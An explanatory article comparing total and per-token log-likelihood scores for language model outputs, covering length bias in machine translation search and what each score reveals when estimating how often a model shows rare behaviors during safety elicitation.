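# Total versus per-token likelihood scores in eliciting and evaluating language model behaviors

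## From token probabilities to one score for a reply

A language model is a computer program that writes a reply to a prompt one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing at each step a probability for every token that could come next. To rank two replies, reward one of them or report a result about it, people need to combine the probabilities of a reply's tokens into a single number. The rule for combining them is called the aggregation. Most people either add the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the total log-likelihood, or average the logarithms, which gives the mean log-likelihood. The two numbers often rank the same replies in opposite orders, so the choice between them can change what safety researchers find when they search for prompts that make a model do something it rarely does.

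### Tokens and the chain rule

Most current models cut text into tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and merges pairs into longer pieces according to a fixed list of rules. These pieces may not look like natural parts of words. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2's tokenizer, which keeps "thanks" as one token but splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing".

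The probability of a token is conditional: it depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. Multiplying these conditional probabilities together gives the probability of the whole reply, by the chain rule of probability. For a prompt x and a reply y made of n tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, calculates the probability of the sentence "she went home" by multiplying four probabilities: that of "she" as the first word, "went" after "she", "home" after "she went", and a special end marker after "she went home". Without the end marker, the product is the probability that a reply begins with those words, whether or not it continues. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, point out that without the marker, the probabilities of all sentences of each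 length would sum to one, so there would be no single distribution over sentences of different lengths.

Jurafsky and Martin also work out the probability of "I want English food", using a simple model in which each word's probability depends only on the word before it and is estimated from queries to a restaurant guide. The five factors, including the end marker, are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, and their product is 0.000031. For longer texts, the product can become too small for a computer to store. A reply of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a probability near 10⁻⁴³⁴, which a computer's standard number format rounds to zero. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In natural logarithms, the restaurant sentence comes to −1.4 − 1.1 − 6.8 − 0.7 − 0.4 = −10.4. The word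 "English", which seldom follows "want" in the data, accounts for nearly two-thirds of that sum. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the token.

The sum is the score of one sequence of tokens, but many token sequences can spell the same text. Vieira and colleagues note that common practice is to score only the sequence the tokenizer would produce. The error from ignoring the others is usually tiny. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated what the other sequences would add and found a gap of no more than 0.5% of the log-likelihood in most cases, though the gap was larger for text full of long, complex words.

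### Eight scores for two replies

The table compares two hypothetical replies to the same prompt. The short reply, S, has 5 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1.0. The long reply, L, has 50 tokens, the first at −6.0 and the other 49 at −0.2. Both counts include the end marker. In the table, ℓₜ is the log-probability of token t, pₜ is its probability, and n is the number of tokens. The last row uses the text's length in bytes. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, and every token in this example takes four.

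| Score | Formula | Reply S | Reply L | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ | −5.0 | −15.8 | S |
| Probability of the exact reply | exp(total) | 0.0067 | 0.00000014 | S |
| Mean log-likelihood | total ÷ n | −1.0 | −0.316 | L |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | exp(−mean) | 2.72 | 1.37 | L |
| Geometric mean token probability | exp(mean) | 0.368 | 0.729 | L |
| Arithmetic mean token probability | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 0.368 | 0.802 | L |
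| Minimum token probability | smallest pₜ | 0.368 | 0.0025 | S |
| Bits per byte (lower is better) | −total ÷ (ln 2 × bytes) | 0.36 | 0.11 | L |

S's total is 10.8 higher than L's, so S is about 49,000 times as probable as L. Each additional token adds zero or a negative number, so the total can never rise as a reply gets longer.

Taking the logarithm preserves the ranking of replies but changes the size of the gaps between their scores, which matters when the score is used as a reward. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained models to reason by rewarding reasoning that made a reference answer more likely. They tried the total, the mean, the plain probability and the arithmetic mean as rewards. On long answers, the models learned nothing from the plain probability, because the chance of an exact match was practically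 zero whatever the reasoning, but the log-probability still worked. For example, raising each of Reply L's 50 log-probabilities by 0.1 increases the total by 5, a large improvement, but increases the plain probability by only 0.00002.

The mean log-likelihood was introduced to correct for the effect of length. Neubig gives the usual reason, that dividing by the number of words makes results from texts of different lengths easier to compare. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length normalization an ad hoc but very widespread solution. Perplexity and its inverse, the geometric mean token probability, express the same score in other units, so they always rank replies as the mean does. Perplexity is more intuitive, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as the geometric mean of the number of real choices open at each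 token. Reply S has a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model had been choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at every step, and reply L has a perplexity of 1.4.

The geometric mean lies between 0 and 1, but *MARS* (2024) notes that it does not correspond to an actual probability distribution. For example, suppose a model writes exactly two tokens, each drawn evenly from ten. Each of the 100 possible replies has a probability of 0.01, and these sum to 1, as the probabilities in a distribution must. Each reply has a geometric mean of 0.1, so the 100 geometric means sum to 10.

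The arithmetic mean token probability averages the probabilities rather than their logarithms, so one very improbable token has a limited effect on the score. Suppose one two-token reply has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, and another has 0.4 and 0.4. The first has the higher arithmetic mean (0.455 to 0.4) but a much lower geometric mean (0.095 to 0.4). In the example of S and L, the two means happen to give the same ranking.

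The minimum token probability scores a reply by its least likely token alone. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared it with the geometric mean as a way to tell correct programs from faulty ones without running them. They measured AUROC, the chance that a correct program scores higher than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to 1,055 Python problems, the minimum reached 0.762 and the geometric mean 0.580. With GPT-4o, the geometric mean did better, reaching 0.729 against 0.705 for the minimum. So the same token probabilities can be informative or nearly useless depending on how they are combined, and which rule does better depends on the model.

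Bits per byte converts the total log-likelihood from natural to base-2 logarithms and divides it by the length of the text in bytes, so that researchers can compare models with different tokenizers. The research group EleutherAI observes that two models can assign the same likelihood to every possible text and still get different per-token scores, because they split the text into different numbers of tokens. Dividing by bytes removes this difference, since the byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, agree, but show that bits per byte is still not neutral between tokenizers, although many papers say it is. They scored untrained models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, the scores varied with vocabulary size and were best at about 24,000 tokens.

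That objection hardly matters for work on a single model, because the tokenizer stays fixed. Per-byte and per-token scores can still rank two of the model's replies differently. If S consisted of long words at eight bytes per token, and L of digits and brackets at two, S would take 0.18 bits per byte and L 0.23, so S would rank above L instead of below it.

### Elicitation, and where likelihood comes in

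Elicitation is the search for prompts that make a model, called the target model, show a given behavior, such as stating a falsehood or helping with a crime. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a second model, an investigator, to write the prompts. A behavior may be a fixed string or anything that fits a description. For the string "over the lazy dog", the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" works, and so does a plain request to repeat the words. Developers usually want to know, ultimately, the behavior rate, which is the probability that a reply sampled from the target model shows the behavior, in any wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define this rate for a single prompt as the probability that a classifier, called a judge, marks a sampled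 reply as harmful. Estimating the rate by counting marked replies fails when the behavior is rare. For example, OpenAI's simulation of deployment estimates how common behaviors are under realistic prompts, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) it loses resolution once events become rare enough.

Likelihoods avoid this problem because the target model can score a reply it would write once in ten million attempts with as little compute as one it writes every time. Researchers use these scores as rewards, filters and evaluation results.

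Li and colleagues use the total log-likelihood of a fixed string y, log p(y | x), as their elicitation reward. An investigator can use this reward to learn which of its prompts came closer to eliciting y.

The score can be used to filter candidates that a model has already written. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) keeps only the reasoning traces in which a model was most confident and judges their quality. It measures confidence on the least probable tokens of a trace, on the grounds that most of the others are generic and carry little information. Using the plain mean over the whole trace instead hardly changed the rankings (a correlation of 0.983), so the aggregation mattered much less here than it did for Bouchard and colleagues. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages confidence over a sliding window and can score a trace by its weakest window or by its final stretch.

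In evaluation, the score is itself the finding, and papers differ on whether to use the total or the per-token score. One common grammar test gives a model pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and counts how often the acceptable one gets the higher likelihood. *TokEval* (2026) compares the totals, following the convention of a standard testing program, even when the two sentences have different numbers of tokens. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) compares log-probability per token on the same kind of pair. Multiple-choice tests with answers of unequal length raise the same issue.

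### Three questions about a reply

Much of the disagreement between scores goes away once it is clear which question someone wants answered.

The total score measures how probable an exact text is. If we sample from the model without altering its probabilities, we will get S word for word about once in 148 replies and L about once in 7.3 million. We can't calculate these figures from the average alone. We also need the number of tokens, which together with the average gives us the total.

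The mean log-probability per token, perplexity and bits per byte all measure how predictable the wording is. L is the more predictable text per token, no matter how unlikely the model is to start writing it.

None of the eight scores gives the behavior rate, which is how often the model shows the behavior. The rate is the sum of p(y | x) over every reply y that shows the behavior, while a likelihood score covers only one such reply. The total does give a lower bound. If S shows the behavior, the rate is at least 0.67%, but other wordings may add almost none of the remaining probability or almost all of it. The mean gives no lower bound, and L's geometric mean of 0.73 would greatly overestimate the rate if the behavior depends on a first token that comes up about once in 400 replies.

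Why the total falls short is easiest to see by splitting it. For any reply that shows the behavior,

total = log(behavior rate) + log(probability of this wording, given the behavior)

Suppose S shows the behavior and one model's behavior rate is 20%. Then its total of −5.0 for S is the sum of −1.6 for the behavior and −3.4 for the wording. A second model with a rate of 1% shows the behavior one-twentieth as often, but it could give S the same total, with −4.6 for the behavior and −0.4 for the wording.

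In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) scored one sentence of dangerous chemical instructions. This took a single pass through the model, but it missed a second sentence that named the same ingredients in the opposite order. Repeated sampling would have caught both, but it would have taken much more computation.

A different formula for scoring the exact text can avoid this problem only if it is not strictly proper. A score is strictly proper if the true distribution over texts gets a better expected score than any other prediction, as it does with the log-likelihood. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that when two or more texts lead to the same outcome, no strictly proper score for exact texts can depend on outcomes alone. Their proof uses two models that give every outcome the same probability but divide it differently among the wordings. A score that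 depends only on outcomes must rate these models equally even when one of them is the true distribution, so it cannot be strictly proper.

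## Why total likelihood favors short text: the evidence from machine translation

Machine translation researchers found between about 2016 and 2020 that total likelihood favors short text. A neural translation system reads a source sentence and writes the translation token by token, so a translation has a total log-likelihood just as a chatbot's reply does. Researchers used search procedures to look for the translation with the highest total, which they expected to be the best one or close to it. When they searched more thoroughly, the results got worse, mainly because the translations became too short.

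### Beam search and exact search

Nobody can check every possible translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) note in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe. The simplest shortcut is greedy search, which writes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several candidates open instead. The number it keeps is the beam size, which is 2 in the example that Neubig works through. The procedure is:

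1. Start from an empty text with a score of zero.
2. Extend each unfinished candidate by every token in the vocabulary, including the end marker, and add the new token's log-probability to the candidate's score.
3. Keep the highest-scoring candidates, up to the beam size, and discard the rest. Finished candidates compete with unfinished ones but grow no further.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the highest-scoring candidate is a finished one.

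Beam search never returns to a candidate it has discarded, so it can miss the most probable text. A wider beam makes fewer such mistakes, but Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that it improved translations only up to a point. The best beam size ranged from 4 (Czech to English) to around 30 (English to Romanian). Beams wider than the best size lowered quality, especially when they didn't divide the scores by sentence length.

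Stahlberg and Byrne built a search that is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation. They first run beam search and use the score of its translation as a threshold. The exact search then follows one branch at a time, adding up log-probabilities, and abandons the branch once its total drops below the threshold. It can do this safely because the total never rises as text gets longer. Whenever the search finds a finished translation that scores above the threshold, it raises the threshold to that score. It tries the end marker first at each step, because finding a finished translation early raises the threshold and reduces later work. When the search ends, the translation that set the final threshold is the most probable one.

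For example, of the two hypothetical replies from the previous section, the short reply S has a total of −5.0, and the first token of the long reply L already has a log-probability of −6.0. Once exact search has scored S, it abandons L after one token, without scoring the 49 easy tokens that follow.

### Why a falling total need not favor short text

A sentence's total likelihood includes the probability of its end marker. *Neural Text Generation*, a practical guide from 2017, says that a model should learn to give the end marker a very low probability until the text is complete. If the model learns this, a cut-off sentence gets a low total despite being short.

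Suppose a good translation has 50 tokens left, each with a log-probability of −0.2. Finishing the sentence adds −10 to the total score, so stopping now scores higher only if the end marker's probability is above about 1 in 22,000. With 100 tokens left, the threshold is about 1 in 485 million. The more text remains, the more accurately the model has to estimate the probability of stopping early, which almost never happens in its training data.

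### The empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 English news sentences into German with a standard version of the Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much the short word sequences in a translation overlap with those in a human reference. They counted a search error for each sentence where the search missed the model's most probable translation.

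| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, consisting only of the end marker. This was almost always so for sentences of over 40 tokens, as one would expect if the probability of ending immediately falls more slowly with sentence length than the probability of a full translation. Beam search had been giving decent results because it often failed to find the most probable translation. Even a beam of 100 missed it 53.6% of the time. Better models reduced the problem, but a larger, highly tuned Transformer still had an empty best translation for 25.8% of sentences.

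Forbidding the empty translation helped little. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the best-scoring ones clustered between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length. So the bias favored short text in general, and the empty translation was its most extreme case.

They then fixed the exact length of the translation, on the 48.3% of sentences where this was practical. With the length set to that of the translation from a beam of 10, exact search matched that beam's BLEU of 37.0. With the length set to that of the human reference, which a real system wouldn't have, it reached 37.9. Total likelihood therefore worked reasonably well for choosing among translations of the same length but failed for comparing translations of different lengths.

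Length normalization replaces the total with the mean per token. This makes exact search harder, because a high-probability token can raise the mean, so a single threshold for discarding partial translations no longer works. Stahlberg and Byrne kept a separate threshold for each length, found the best total at each length, then divided by length. On the same sentences, normalization raised exact search from 27.2 BLEU to 36.4, and the translations went from 26% too short to 3% too long. That is still below the 37.0 that a beam of 10 reached using the total. With normalization, the same beam scored 36.3, so the search method was not limiting quality. Normalization corrected the lengths but did not make the score a better guide to translation quality.

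### Label bias and the budget for a sentence

*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) attributes both the short translations and the harm from wide beams to label bias. When a model writes token by token, the probabilities it assigns to all the ways of continuing a given beginning must sum to 1. If it gives a beginning too much probability, it therefore can't remove the excess when it scores later tokens.

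Their example is a toy system that translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word. After reading only "un", the system can't determine whether to write "a" or "an". Suppose it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. When it reads "hélicoptère", it divides the 0.6 among "a helicopter", "a chopper" and "a whirlybird", which get 0.2 each if the split is even. "An" has only one possible continuation, "autogyro", so "an autogyro" gets the full 0.4 and is the most probable translation. Greedy search would have avoided this by dropping "an" at the first step.

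The end marker is an extreme case of "an", since it allows only one continuation, the empty one. Murray and Chiang show this with a sentence about British rowers winning Olympic gold. The empty translation has a total log-likelihood of −10.1, and the correct translation falls below that by its third token. The end marker ranks only 622nd among the possible first tokens, so a beam narrower than 622 discards the empty translation at the first step, but a beam wide enough to keep it ends up selecting it.

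In their Russian-to-English system, widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 cut BLEU from 24.9 to 3.7. The translations shrank from 90% to 31% of the correct length, and 37.3% were empty.

Eikema and Aziz (2020) reject this diagnosis in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* They argue that label bias arises when a model must commit to an output before it has received all of its input, as the toy system does. A normal translation model has access to the whole source sentence at every step. Murray and Chiang acknowledge that difference, but say that such a model can still overestimate the probability of the end marker. The budget argument depends only on that overestimate, so it holds whether or not "label bias" is the right name for the cause.

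### Three corrections, applied to S and L

Each correction changes the score that the search tries to maximize. With n for the number of tokens:

- Length normalization: total ÷ n
- Word reward: total + γ × n, where γ is a fixed bonus per token
- Google's length penalty: total ÷ ((5 + n)^α ÷ (5 + 1)^α), where α sets the strength

The length penalty comes from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). Google's engineers first divided by n, then got better results dividing by n^α, usually with α between 0.6 and 0.7, and finally settled on the formula above. In that formula they used α = 0.2 for most experiments, along with a coverage penalty that lowers the score of translations that skip parts of the source sentence.

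| Score | Reply S (5 tokens) | Reply L (50 tokens) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −5.0 | −15.8 | S |
| Length normalization | −1.0 | −0.32 | L |
| Division by n^α, α = 0.6 | −1.9 | −1.5 | L |
| Google's length penalty, α = 0.2 | −4.5 | −10.1 | S |
| Word reward, γ = 0.6 | −2.0 | +14.2 | L |

The ranking depends on the settings as well as the formula. L overtakes S once the word reward γ passes 0.24, or once α in Google's final formula passes about 0.67. With γ at 0.6, any token with a probability above 0.55 raises the score. Each of L's easy tokens adds 0.4, and L ends up with a positive score, which can't be the logarithm of any probability.

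Murray and Chiang tuned γ by raising it when the system's translations were shorter than human ones and lowering it when they were longer. The best value ranged from 0.35 to 1.20 depending on the languages, and it changed with the beam size. This supports Stahlberg and Byrne's complaint that such corrections have no basis in probability and often need retuning for each beam size.

Both corrections that Murray and Chiang tested nearly eliminated the harm from wide beams. At a beam of 1,000, the Russian system's score rose from 3.7 BLEU to 25.7 with the word reward and to 25.3 with length normalization. They judge the reward slightly better overall, but the gap is small and sometimes reverses. On German to English with a beam of 50, normalization scored 31.0 and the reward 30.6.

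Google's results suggest that length was partly a proxy for completeness. On English to French, BLEU was 30.3 with no correction and at most 31.2 with the length penalty alone. The coverage penalty alone raised it to 31.4, and adding the length penalty gave no further gain. After Google trained the model further with reinforcement learning to improve translation quality directly, neither correction made much difference. The engineers attribute this to the model having already learned not to leave things out.

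### The most probable output can be untypical

Eikema and Aziz argue that much of the problem comes from searching for the most probable output at all. That output, called the mode, may look nothing like what the model usually writes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with repeated draws between two outcomes, like flips of a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. But that sequence comes up about once in five billion tries, and a typical run has about 80 heads.

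Eikema and Aziz sampled from translation models without altering the probabilities, to see what the models usually produce. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 translations of each sentence. On text like the training data, the samples were reasonably close in length to human translations, whereas beam search translations were usually too short. The models had therefore learned roughly how long a translation should be.

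The models also spread their probability thinly. On that same familiar text, the distinct translations among 1,000 samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the languages. On the separate test sets for Sinhala and Nepali, they covered less than 1%. When probability is spread this thinly, the most probable output can still be rare. If the empty translation has a probability of 0.0005 and a million good translations share the rest equally, the empty one is about 500 times as probable as any other single translation, but it will appear only about once in 2,000 samples. In Eikema and Aziz's samples, the empty translation never appeared for most sentences, and where it did, it appeared 1.2 times per 1,000 samples on average.

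As an alternative to the mode, they tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the sample that most resembles the other samples. An empty translation resembles nothing else, so it isn't picked. With only 30 samples per sentence, this method scored higher than beam search on the Sinhala and Nepali test sets (26.0 versus 24.3 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference), but lower on German (34.4 versus 37.1). Abandoning the mode therefore did not always improve translations, at least with so few samples.

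Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfect model can have a useless mode. Suppose a scientific abstract could be written in 2^100 equally good ways, and a tiny share of the training examples are instead drawn from ten bad texts, such as an empty page. Even if that share is one in a trillion, each bad text is still far more common than any particular good abstract. A model that has learned the data perfectly must then rank a bad text first, although it would write one only once in a trillion samples. It takes more noise to spoil the mode when there are fewer good answers. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, the ten bad texts would have to make up over a third of the data before one of them ranked first.

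### Do large language models still show the bias?

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. With LLaMA, a model trained only to continue text, the most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. For two versions fine-tuned to answer users, Alpaca and Guanaco, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Fine-tuning on complete answers evidently makes an empty reply much less probable. The most probable replies still weren't good, though. Guanaco's were often pieces of the prompt, and dividing by length doesn't fix that, since copied text can be as long as a real answer.

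Researchers confirmed that the total works much better for comparing translations of the same length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, their translation model's most probable output was empty, with a total log-probability of −7.91. The best 4-token translation, "Four people died", scored −9.22, and the best 10-token one scored −10.63. The best 12-token one, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", scored −9.60, higher than the best at 6, 8 or 10 tokens. So although a text's total falls as the model adds tokens, the best total at each length doesn't fall steadily as length increases.

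The evidence for newer models is less direct because it comes from samples and approximate search. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) finds that among replies sampled from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, longer ones had lower totals on every task, with a correlation close to −1 on one task. This follows from the arithmetic and would hold for a flawless model too, but it becomes a bias when someone uses the total to choose. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models that sorted texts into categories by total probability heavily overused short labels such as "Sports", and averaging over tokens did not fully fix this. *LBR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that recommend products. These models can only write the names of items in a catalog, so some tokens carry much more information than others, and dividing the total by the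 number of tokens treats them all alike.

Wide beams no longer appear to be harmful in every case. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), a beam of 7 improved a dedicated translation model's output from English into about half of 124 target languages. *Salute the Classic* (2024) suggests that the beam problem may not apply to large language models. In its main comparison, which used a fine-tuned Llama 2, a beam of 5 scored 41.6 BLEU and random sampling scored 39.2. But a beam of 5 was also safe in older systems, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of a much wider search.

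On reasoning problems, wider search often fails for reasons that have little to do with short text. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger beams left accuracy flat or lowered it on hard mathematics and science questions. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search over whole reasoning steps and scored them by perplexity, which already corrects for length. Increasing the beam from 1 to 4 left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of two others by 5.4 and 3.9 points. They attribute this to noise in the score. With more candidates, a wrong one is more likely to get the highest score by luck. When they replaced perplexity with a model trained to judge reasoning steps, all three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

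Beam search software today may not maximize the total. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) used the beam search in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. This version adds length normalization, and in their tests it found less probable answers than low-temperature sampling, which favors probable tokens at each step. Anyone using such a tool to find a model's most probable reply would need to check which score it maximizes.

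### What carries over to elicitation

Much elicitation work scores a text chosen in advance. If an investigator tries many prompts for one fixed string, the string's length never changes, so the total and the mean rank the prompts identically, and the length bias seen in translation does not affect the ranking. The bias can return when people compare different strings. A rule that counts a behavior as elicited once the total exceeds −10 would accept S and reject L, whatever the two replies contain.

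If the score leaves out the end marker, it measures how likely a reply is to begin with the string, so a model's errors about when to stop don't affect it. A string still gets a lower total than its own opening words, as it should, because every reply that begins with the whole string also begins with those words.

Searching for the most probable reply that shows a behavior is much closer to what the translation researchers did. Requiring the behavior excludes the empty reply, but so did Stahlberg and Byrne's minimum length, and many of their best-scoring translations were still close to that minimum. A search for the most probable harmful answer would likely favor the tersest wording that the judge accepts, perhaps a bare agreement to help without any instructions. Sampling many replies and keeping the one with the highest total has the same bias, since with enough samples it finds the mode.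 Fixing the length avoids this. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) looks for memorized text by comparing only continuations of the same length, so no candidate gains by stopping early.

This evidence doesn't imply that models write too little when people sample from them. Estimating a behavior rate by counting sampled replies also avoids the bias toward short text, because the replies aren't chosen by their total likelihood. A model's most probable reply can still be rare, as the empty translations show, so a developer who finds that this reply is harmless has learned very little about how often the model produces harmful ones.

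## What averaging per token hides

Dividing the total log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes much of the advantage of short text, but it also shrinks the part of the score that depends on how rare a behavior is. A long reply can have a high mean log-likelihood even if the model almost never behaves that way.

### Splitting the score

For a reply that shows the behavior, the total is, as before, the log of the behavior rate plus the log-probability of the wording, given the behavior. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, because such a reply can't occur without the behavior occurring too. If B is the set of all replies to a prompt x that show the behavior, dividing by the number of tokens n gives the mean:

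mean = log p(B | x) ÷ n + log p(y | x, B) ÷ n

The behavior rate is the same whichever reply we score, so its contribution to the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The wording's contribution doesn't shrink this way, because each additional token adds its own log-probability to the sum. For a long reply, the mean therefore comes close to measuring how predictable the wording is, given that the model is showing the behavior.

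Suppose a reply shows the behavior exactly when it begins with reply L's improbable first token. The behavior rate is then exp(−6), about 0.25%. L's total probability, 1 in 7.3 million, is far lower than this rate because it also counts the improbability of the other 49 tokens. L's geometric mean probability per token, 73%, is far higher than the rate.

If the model always began with that token, the behavior rate would rise 400-fold, to 100%, but the geometric mean would rise only nine percentage points, from 73% to 82%. Padding L with another 450 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.2, would raise its geometric mean almost as much, to 81%, while leaving the behavior just as rare.

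Behavior rates of 1% and one in a million differ by 9.2 in log-probability. Averaged over a 500-token reply, that is 0.018 per token, the difference between geometric mean token probabilities of 70% and 68.7%. Ordinary variation in wording would easily obscure a gap this small. If token log-probabilities varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the means of 500-token replies would have a standard deviation of 0.045, more than twice the gap.

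The total doesn't solve this. It ranks replies of equal length exactly as the mean does, and the variation in wording would swamp the 9.2 just as much. But the total is harder to misread, because −178 is unlikely to be mistaken for a frequency, while people can easily take "70%" to mean that the model is likely to write such a reply.

### Where a reply turns toward a behavior

The improbability of a rare behavior has to show up somewhere in the reply. After each token, there is some chance that the finished reply will show the behavior. This chance starts at the behavior rate and, for a reply that shows the behavior, ends at 100%. Before any token, it equals the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by their probabilities. It follows that

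probability of a token ≤ chance before it ÷ chance after it

A single token that takes the chance from 0.25% to 100% can't itself have a probability above 0.25%. L's first token is a decision token of this kind. But a reply can also make the same change gradually, for example through twenty tokens that each have a probability of 74% and multiply the chance by about 1.35. None of these tokens would look unusual, so the minimum token probability would miss the change completely.

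Most of the evidence on decision tokens comes from mathematics problems, where researchers can check whether a continuation ends in the right answer. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) includes a solution by GPT-4o with 529 continuations sampled after each token. The chance of a correct answer started at 31%, and a few tokens each changed it by 20 percentage points or more. One of these tokens had a probability of 31% and another 12%, while many tokens much less probable than the first made little difference. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) reports almost no correlation between a token's probability and the chance that it is a turning point, though turning points were slightly more probable than other tokens.

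In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens that turn a solution toward failure. They tested seven models on 230 problems, continued each solution 64 times from every token, and marked a "cliff" wherever the success rate dropped by more than 10 points plus a margin for sampling error. Depending on the model, 38% to 82% of the cliffs were the model's top choice at that point. Some of these are probably noise, because 48% of Qwen3-8B's cliffs had a probability of at least 99%, and by the averaging rule above, such a token can't lower the chance of success by more than one point. Still, the cliffs as a group had a real effect. On failed solutions to one set of school-level problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60% of the time when restarted just before the first cliff and 23% when restarted just after it.

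These turning points also seem to be few. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes the chance of each outcome as changing smoothly along a reply, with only occasional sharp turns. In a reply of n tokens, the mean gives each turn a weight of 1/n, the same as any other token. The minimum depends on a single token, which is often just an odd choice of word.

None of these studies looked at behaviors as rare as the ones safety researchers worry about. A model that solves a problem 31% of the time can start toward a correct solution with a fairly likely token. If a behavior occurs only once in a million replies, the tokens that lead to it must have a combined probability of one in a million or less, but this improbability can be spread over any number of tokens.

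### Typical text and unusually predictable text

A reply with a very high mean log-probability per token is not necessarily an especially good example of what a model writes. For the biased coin from the previous section, a typical run of 100 flips has 80 heads and a mean log-probability of −0.50 per flip, and more than nine runs in ten fall between −0.39 and −0.61. The all-heads run scores −0.22, which is higher than practically any run anyone will ever see.

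Long samples from the same source tend to have a similar mean negative log-probability per symbol, because unusually likely and unusually unlikely symbols average out. These means are close to the source's entropy, which is the same quantity averaged over everything the source might produce. Information theorists call the sequences near this level the typical set. A sequence can fall outside the set by being too surprising or too predictable.

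The classical theorem assumes a source that runs indefinitely with stable statistics, and *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that a language model that can end its text doesn't qualify. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version that does apply to such models. As a model's text gets longer, its mean negative log-probability converges to the average entropy of the token distributions the model computed while generating it. This average differs between texts, depending on how uncertain the model was at each step. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that the spread of the mean across samples shrank rapidly within the first 10 tokens.

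Yang and colleagues also measured how many plausible next tokens a model effectively has at each step. Training a model to be a helpful assistant cut this number by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. At the start of a reply, it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2. The number usually fell further as the reply went on. So most tokens in a long reply from an assistant model are easy to predict from the ones before them, whatever the reply is about, and these tokens dominate the mean.

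Mudireddy and colleagues give an example of text that is too predictable. Llama 3.1 8B has memorized passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, and these excerpts score above the typical level for text the model would write itself. The model assigns about 99% probability to each token of the *Alice* excerpt. At that rate, it would on average depart from the original after about 100 tokens, and would reproduce 1,000 tokens word for word only about once in 23,000 attempts.

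High likelihood doesn't indicate good writing either. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate stories and news summaries produced by several methods. The best-rated texts had log-likelihoods close to the model's expected level, as human-written texts did, while the worst-rated ones tended to be much more predictable. The pattern remained when the researchers divided log-likelihood by length.

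In elicitation, a reply can also have a typical mean and still show a very rare behavior, because one improbable decision token hardly moves an average over 500 tokens. A developer can infer that the wording is ordinary for the model if the mean is near the typical level, or unusually predictable if it is well above, but can't infer how often the model gets into the situation where it would write that way.

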